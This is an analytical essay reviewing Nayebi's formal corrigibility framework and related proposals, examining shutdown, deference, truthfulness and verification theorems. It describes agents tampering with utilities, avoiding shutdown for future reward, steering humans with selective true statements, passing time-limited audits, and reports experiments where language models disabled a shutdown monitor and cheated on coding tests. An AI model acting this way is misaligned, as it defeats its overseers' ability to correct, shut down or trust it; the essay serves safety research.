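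The proof for truthfulness has a more serious problem, because it replaces each false sentence with a true one, but the assistant may not know which of its sentences are false. Suppose it is 99% sure that nothing uses the database. The engineer will approve the move if the assistant states this as a fact, but not if it only describes the log. The move is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and switching off is worth 0. Making the claim gains 0.98 points on average for the task. It also has a 1% chance of losing 44 points for truthfulness, or 0.44 on average, so the assistant does better by making the claim. A larger weight for truthfulness lowers the risk that the assistant will accept, but no finite weight brings it to zero. Theorem 1's guarantee of truthfulness therefore holds only for sentences whose truth the assistant can determine from what it sees.

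### How a weighted sum escapes the no-go result

The weighted sum of the five heads is a single number, so the no-go result should apply to it too. Nayebi answers that the weight gaps let the four safety heads dominate the bounded task reward. The bound matters, because no finite penalty can reliably outweigh an unlimited reward.

But this does not deal with tampering. With the example weights, the agent can earn at most 57 points per round, so in the no-go setting it would earn more than 114 in every round after it tampers. An agent that discounts each successive round by 10% could earn at most 570 points by behaving well. It would earn more than 925 by tampering, even with the worst possible score in the round when it tampers. Larger weights do not help, because the tampering constant grows with them.

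The no-go result does not apply to Theorem 1, mainly because the theorem describes a different game, with one round and no such tampering action. In practice, Nayebi would build the five utilities into the agent so that it cannot change them. The workshop version also penalizes changes to the utilities or their weights, as an added item on the low-impact list. A one-time penalty would still be too small to stop the tampering in the example. An agent that judged the future by its current utilities, as Holtman's does, would have no reason to tamper to get the larger number. Separate heads may make the agent easier to inspect and adjust, but the protection in Theorem 1 comes from rewarding deference directly and limiting everything else. A single reward function can also do this.

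### What people have to do

The assistant waits for approval before every action. If a coding agent ran hundreds of commands an hour, its overseer would have to make hundreds of good decisions an hour. If the overseer approves everything, the assistant remains corrigible but may do harm.

Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor net human benefit guarantees the other. In his first example, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human always approves. A corrigible assistant waits, tells the truth and obeys, so the result is −2. Even a perfect overseer would get −1, because switching off is also harmful. In his second example, the action is slightly beneficial and switching off is worth 0. An assistant that disables the off switch and acts at once does some good, but it is not corrigible.

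To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi uses shutdown instructability, a concept from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's 2023 work. It requires that the assistant shut down when told to, that the human switch it off whenever the action looks worse than switching off, and that switching off not be harmful on average. Under these conditions, the expected value for the human is at least zero.

The requirement on the human is demanding, because the assistant can choose which true things to mention. Once the safety heads are satisfied, it picks the message that will earn the most task reward, given how the human is likely to respond. It can also stay silent, which counts as truthful. If the task reward is wrong, the assistant may therefore mention only facts that favor a bad action, and a vigilant human has to allow for this when deciding. The assistant can also use true statements to persuade the human to switch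 it off when that scores better, which arguably violates the condition against causing the button to be pressed. Nayebi relies on the low-impact head to block true but misleading messages that lead to irreversible outcomes. This doesn't cover harms that people could reverse but would still rather avoid.

### Where "don't kill everyone" belongs

In the online discussion of Nayebi's two papers, a reader suggested that "don't kill all the humans" should be part of the core, because dead people cannot correct anything. Nayebi replied that the rule could go on the low-impact head's list. The reader thought this was too low a priority, since deference and an off switch are pointless if nobody is left. Nayebi agreed that the rule could go under switch access instead, but he considered the low-impact head sufficient because killing everyone would destroy so many future options at once that the penalty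 would act as a hard constraint.

With the example weights, this works for an action that is certain to kill everyone. If survival is the only item on the list, the action loses 21 points, and the task reward can make up at most 2. But the head measures expected changes, so an action with a 1% chance of killing everyone loses only 0.21 points, which the task reward can outweigh. Moving survival to switch access raises the loss only to 0.23. Theorem 1 avoids the problem by assuming that every nonzero penalty is at least 0.1.

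Nayebi suggests either rounding smaller penalties up, for example to 0.1, or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up would make the assistant treat a one-in-a-billion risk like a 10% risk and avoid both no matter how much its work on the task suffered, which could rule out nearly everything useful. Using a threshold would mean the assistant was not penalized for some small risks of catastrophe. The size of the risks that designers want the assistant to avoid therefore matters more here than which of the two heads covers survival.

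### Two recent alternatives

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes an ordinary goal and changes the reward the agent gets from it. First, the agent is allowed to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on other ways to prevent updates, such as disabling a button. Then, whether or not it refuses, the agent receives the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It therefore chooses the same actions as before but accepts updates. The agent considers only its immediate reward, but that reward includes a prediction of long-term results under the original goal.

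Hudson tested the idea by describing the transformed goal to three language models in their prompts. The models faced coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% with the transformed goal. Even with the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time.

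Unlike Nayebi's assistant, Hudson's agent does not need approval for each action. This makes it more practical, but Hudson acknowledges that it can do damage before anyone sends an update. An extension covers successors if designers can list the actions that would create incorrigible agents.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) stay closer to the off-switch game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They argue that people sometimes cannot compare two options and, if forced to choose, may answer differently the next time, which makes them look irrational. They would let preferences be incomplete, so that people can leave such options unranked, because an assistant has less reason to defer to someone who seems irrational.

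For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues want a true lexicographic order, in which no gain on the task can make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction. With ordinary numbers, enough small gains add up to more than any loss. Non-Archimedean utilities prevent this by making some differences infinitely larger than others. If Nayebi's heads were ranked this way, the assistant in the database example would not accept even a 1% risk of a false statement for the sake of the task.

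Another reader pointed out in the online discussion that an agent that maximizes expected value in strict order may never get to its lower priorities, because almost any choice slightly changes the chance of meeting the top one. Nayebi replied that his safety heads are one-step tests that do not require long-term predictions. This is a good answer for deference, because the assistant always knows whether it is waiting. It is weaker for truthfulness and impact, which depend on a world that the assistant sees only in part.

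## Guarantees over many rounds, with learning errors and tampering

Theorem 1 describes an assistant that knows its five utilities exactly, maximizes them perfectly and plays a single round. A real assistant would learn its utilities from data, plan imperfectly and keep working for a long time. Someone might also tamper with it. Nayebi allows for errors in Theorem 2 and for many rounds in Theorem 3. He then asks what an inspector can find out about an agent that an attacker has modified.

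### One round with imperfect learning

Theorem 2 allows two kinds of error. The model error is the largest gap, over everything that could happen in the round, between the total score the assistant has learned and the true one. The control error is how far the assistant's average score falls short of the best possible average. The total error, ε, is the control error plus four times the model error. The assistant fails if it doesn't wait, sends a false message, or changes anything on its list of other goals. The theorem states that

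probability of failure ≤ Cε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

Each Δ is a safety margin, the least that the assistant gains on average by replacing one kind of failure with safe behavior. With the example weights (34, 23, 22, 21 and 1), a task reward of at most 1 and a smallest impact penalty of 0.1, the margins are 1 for waiting, 21 for truthfulness and 0.1 for low impact. If every avoidable impact lowers the assistant's score by at least 0.1 points, and its average loss is at most 0.01, it can have such impacts at most 10% of the time. The other two kinds of failure add at most about 1%. C is therefore about 11, and a total error of 0.01 allows the assistant to fail up to about 11% of the time.

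An error of 0.01 is already very small for a total score that can range from −101 to 57. Even with perfect planning, the learned total must be within 0.0025 of its true value. If all five heads can be wrong by the same amount, each must be within about 0.000025. Designers can relax this requirement by raising the safety weights relative to the task weight, but by a factor of less than 20, because the same weights magnify errors in the safety heads.

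Some of this strictness is unnecessary. Nayebi measures the control error against the true utilities, so it already includes any harm from learning the wrong ones, and the model error could be left out. If the control error were measured against the learned utilities instead, adding twice the model error would be enough.

A more serious difficulty is that the model error is a maximum, while the paper's abstract describes heads learned to a certain mean-squared error. That is an average, which can be tiny even when a head is badly wrong in a rare situation. Suppose the truthfulness head is perfect except in one situation in a million, where it scores a lie as the truth. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but in that situation the total is off by 44 points, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Testers are unlikely to find such an error by sampling, as with the rare situations in the agreement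 paper.

Theorem 2 also inherits Theorem 1's problem with truthfulness. The assistant that is 99% sure nobody uses the database maximizes its score by stating this as fact, and the statement is false 1% of the time. The assistant makes no learning or planning error, so its probability of failure would be zero according to Theorem 2.

The theorem's second part gives a minimum for the human's average benefit, again assuming a vigilant overseer and a shutdown that does no harm on average. With an error of 0.01, the average benefit is at least −0.11. If the task is worth 0.5 on average whenever the assistant behaves safely, the average benefit cannot be negative when the error is below about 0.03.

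### Many rounds and sub-agents

In the longer game, the assistant and the human repeat the one-round game a fixed number of times, T. The discount factor, γ, is how much each round counts relative to the one before. It was 0.9 in the earlier examples.

The assistant can now also start sub-agents, so the remaining condition applies: any agents it builds must obey shutdown commands too. Nayebi meets this condition by defining the action that starts a sub-agent so that the new agent always inherits the five heads. This is a requirement on the designers. The proof has no separate step for sub-agents and counts only the assistant's own failures. If each sub-agent independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of a hundred would fail would be 63%. Designers would also have to prevent the assistant from starting an agent in another way, such as by writing an ordinary program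 that runs a different model.

### The conditions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 bounds the probability that the assistant fails at least once in T rounds by

ε_γ · C_Δ · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

Here ε_γ is the control error plus 4/(1−γ) times the model error. C_Δ is calculated like C, except that each margin is first reduced by

ε₀ = 2B_max · γ/(1−γ),

where B_max is the largest possible size of one round's score, 101 with the example weights. The amount ε₀ is the most that a choice now could change the assistant's score in all later rounds together. The theorem requires every margin to be larger than ε₀, so that misbehaving now can never pay off later.

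This condition is very hard to meet. The low-impact margin is always smaller than the low-impact weight α₄, and the other three safety weights are larger than α₄, so B_max is more than four times the margin. The margin can therefore exceed ε₀ only if γ is below 1/9, and accounting for the margin for waiting lowers that limit to 1/11. With the example weights, γ has to be below 0.0005, which means the assistant would have to value the next round less than 1/2000 as much as the current one.

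In the appendix to the July 2025 preprint, Nayebi puts the limit on γ as high as 1/3, arguing that designers can raise α₄. But the other safety weights have to stay above α₄, so raising it also raises them and B_max. For larger values of γ, he recommends reward clipping (capping the size of the rewards). Clipping can't work once γ reaches 1/2, because ε₀ is then at least 2b if each round's score lies between −b and b, and no margin can exceed 2b. The February 2026 workshop version keeps the same condition.

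The condition reflects a real incentive as well as a cautious proof. Suppose γ is 0.9, the engineer on duty is about to switch the assistant off, later engineers would let it continue, and the heads score nothing once it is off. If the assistant waits, it earns 56 points this round and nothing afterward. If it acts without asking, the engineer has no chance to reply. The assistant then scores −57 at worst this round, if it stays silent or truthful, and earns about 56 points in each later round by waiting. Over a long series of rounds, the discounted total is about 447 points, so the assistant avoids the shutdown to keep earning points for deferring in later rounds.

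Designers could remove this incentive by giving a switched-off assistant the same 56 points a round. Waiting would then be worth about 560 points. The definitions don't include such a rule, and the deference head appears to score 0 in any round without a move.

### Do the safety heads look ahead?

In the online discussion of the two papers, the reader who doubted strict rankings also argued that an agent can be certain which choice best serves its first priority only if it looks just a short way ahead or treats most of the world as irrelevant. The reader called such an agent deontological, meaning that it follows rules about its own actions instead of aiming at outcomes.

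Nayebi meant his reply that the safety heads are one-step tests to answer this too. He argued that discounting puts no pressure on the safety heads, because only the task head looks far ahead and it comes last. The reader agreed that this holds in the formalism but said the challenge was to build an actual AI that is short-sighted in the right way.

The reader conceded too much. Although each head scores only one round, the assistant in Theorem 3 maximizes the sum of all the heads over all the rounds, which can make it avoid shutdown, as the example above shows. Nayebi's reply would be right for an assistant that chose each move by that round's safety scores and looked ahead only for the task. That assistant would wait at any discount factor, as long as the weight gaps allowed for the larger task reward it could earn over many rounds. Guaranteeing this would require a new theorem, though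 probably one that is easier to prove.

### Errors grow with the number of rounds

The failure bound in Theorem 3 is proportional to the error, as Nayebi emphasizes for the single round, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.05, which some other choices of weights allow, the last factor for five rounds is

1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421.

If every nonzero impact penalty is 1 and the weights are 205, 102, 101, 100 and 1, the full bound is about 10,600 times the error, so an error of 0.0001 is enough to make it useless.

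The growth comes from measuring the control error over the whole game. At this discount factor, a point in the fifth round counts only 1/160,000 as much as a point in the first, so an assistant can misbehave every time in the fifth round and still have an almost perfect total. If the theorem required the assistant to plan nearly optimally from every round onward, not only from the first, the bound would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds, although the condition on γ would remain.

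### The control meter and the benefit to people

People may also lose control of an AI system gradually. Nayebi represents this with a control meter that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when control is lost. Each action adds its risk, which the designers assign, plus random noise that averages to zero. An assistant counts as corrigible over many rounds only if none of its actions raises the meter's expected reading more than doing nothing would. Because the assigned risks are never negative, this rules out practically every action with a risk above zero.

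By Theorem 3, if the assistant never fails, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For a level of one half and a hundred rounds, the bound is 99.9%. It is so weak because the proof allows for jumps of as much as 1 in a single round. If the designers knew that the noise never moved the meter by more than 0.01 in a round, the same inequality would give a bound of about four in a million.

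Even the stronger version would depend on an assumption that the heads don't enforce. None of the heads scores the meter, which Nayebi describes as a device for the proof. If the assistant waits, tells the truth and gets approval for an action that the designers rated as risky, the meter rises even though the assistant has not failed as the theorem defines failure.

The last part of Theorem 3 compares the human's benefit with what it would be if the assistant were switched off at the start. It requires g ≥ B, where B is the largest possible task reward in one round. Nayebi calls g a "minimum total" at one point in the theorem, which suggests a sum over all rounds. But in the appendix, he defines g as the lowest expected task reward in any single safe round, and then multiplies it by the discounted number of rounds. On that reading, g can't exceed B, so the condition holds only if every safe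 round has an expected task reward of B, and the theorem then permits no error.

This part could probably be repaired. The proof assumes that switching off might be worth as much as the best possible action. If the designers knew that switching off was worth 0, g would only have to be positive, which would leave some room for error.

### Why nobody can check every modified agent

All these results assume that the five heads are still in place, but an attacker might overwrite them. An inspector would then need to determine whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, and Nayebi proves that no program can do this correctly for every agent and environment.

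The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing visible while it runs P one step at a time, then disables its off switch if P stops. The agent is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem. For example, if P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, deciding whether the agent is safe would require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

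An inspector who runs an unsafe agent for long enough, trying every possible course of events, will eventually see the violation, but if the agent is safe, the inspector may never know whether to keep waiting. Nayebi adds a corollary for scalable oversight, a family of methods such as debate that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Even an inspector who could consult the records of such a method as an infallible source would face a new version of the halting problem.

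The theorem concerns a checker for all agents and leaves open whether an inspector can verify a particular one. An agent that does nothing is plainly safe, and designers can choose agents that are easier to analyze. Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle an inspector could check every state of a given machine. But Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and in a feasible time, even if it only has to cover finite hardware. The proof uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in some finite structure.

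### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi proposes that inspectors check only a limited number of steps, and calls the result a "decidable island". According to his Proposition 5, a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the problem's size) whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. He also states that the check can protect private data.

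The word "exactly" is a problem. Suppose an agent picks random values for the true-or-false variables in a logical formula and disables its off switch only if those values make the formula true. This agent takes one step, and it is safe if and only if the formula has no solution. A fast method for recognizing safe agents would therefore also decide whether any such formula has a solution. Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, can be turned into a question of this kind. Proposition 5 as written would give a fast randomized method for all of them, which would be one of the biggest results in computer science.

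Nayebi's test in the appendix does not check whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. It runs the agent many times, records whether each run contained a violation, adds random noise to protect privacy, and averages the results. The agent passes as "safe" if the average is below 1/4. If the formula has a single solution, the agent misbehaves about once in 10³⁰ runs and will almost certainly pass. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs will normally pass too. The definition has no tolerance for these errors, and the 2026 version still requires exactly zero.

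In a correct version, the inspector would only have to distinguish agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave with at least some probability p, and either verdict would be acceptable for agents in between. Sampling can do this, but to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, the inspector needs about 3/p runs, or three million if p is one in a million. If the inspector adds noise to every result, as in the appendix, the number rises to trillions. Adding noise once to the final count would require far fewer runs.

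The privacy claim is also narrower than it may seem, because it depends on the inspector already being able to run the agent. Nayebi writes that the check reveals only whether the agent is safe, so a company would not have to disclose its model's weights. In the proof, the company sends nothing and the inspector runs the whole test alone, so the check reveals nothing new.

In his talk slides, Nayebi recommends repeated audits of limited length, which is sensible advice even without the proposition. An agent that behaves well only for the length of the audit will pass, so auditors would have to start some tests from states the agent reaches after long use.

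### From theorems to trained models

In the first version of the paper, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested how developers could approximate each head using current language models. For deference, they could use the probability the model assigns to ending its output. For truthfulness, they could check statements against retrieved documents, and for low impact, they could measure how much an action changes the model's internal representation of the situation. The task head would be the ordinary reward from human feedback.

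These stand-ins are at best loosely related to the definitions. A model may readily end its reply but not be ready to wait for approval before deleting a file. Factual tests measure a model's average accuracy, whereas the theorems limit its worst error. Nayebi acknowledged that the truthfulness and impact measures worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

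In his November 2025 revision, Nayebi changed the paper's opening claim from offering an implementable framework to offering a formal solution. The workshop version leaves out the list of stand-ins and describes the results as a guide to what developers should estimate, since they are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

No one appears to have trained a model that uses the five heads. The papers report no experiments with one, and the NeuroAgents Lab's announcements up to June 2026 don't mention any. That month the lab released ROGUE, a preprint about misaligned behavior that arises when AI agents use computers for ordinary tasks. Hudson's experiments on corrigible goals used a different design and don't show how well the five heads would work. Nobody has yet measured how accurately a model can learn Nayebi's heads, or how much useful work it would still do while waiting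 for approval.
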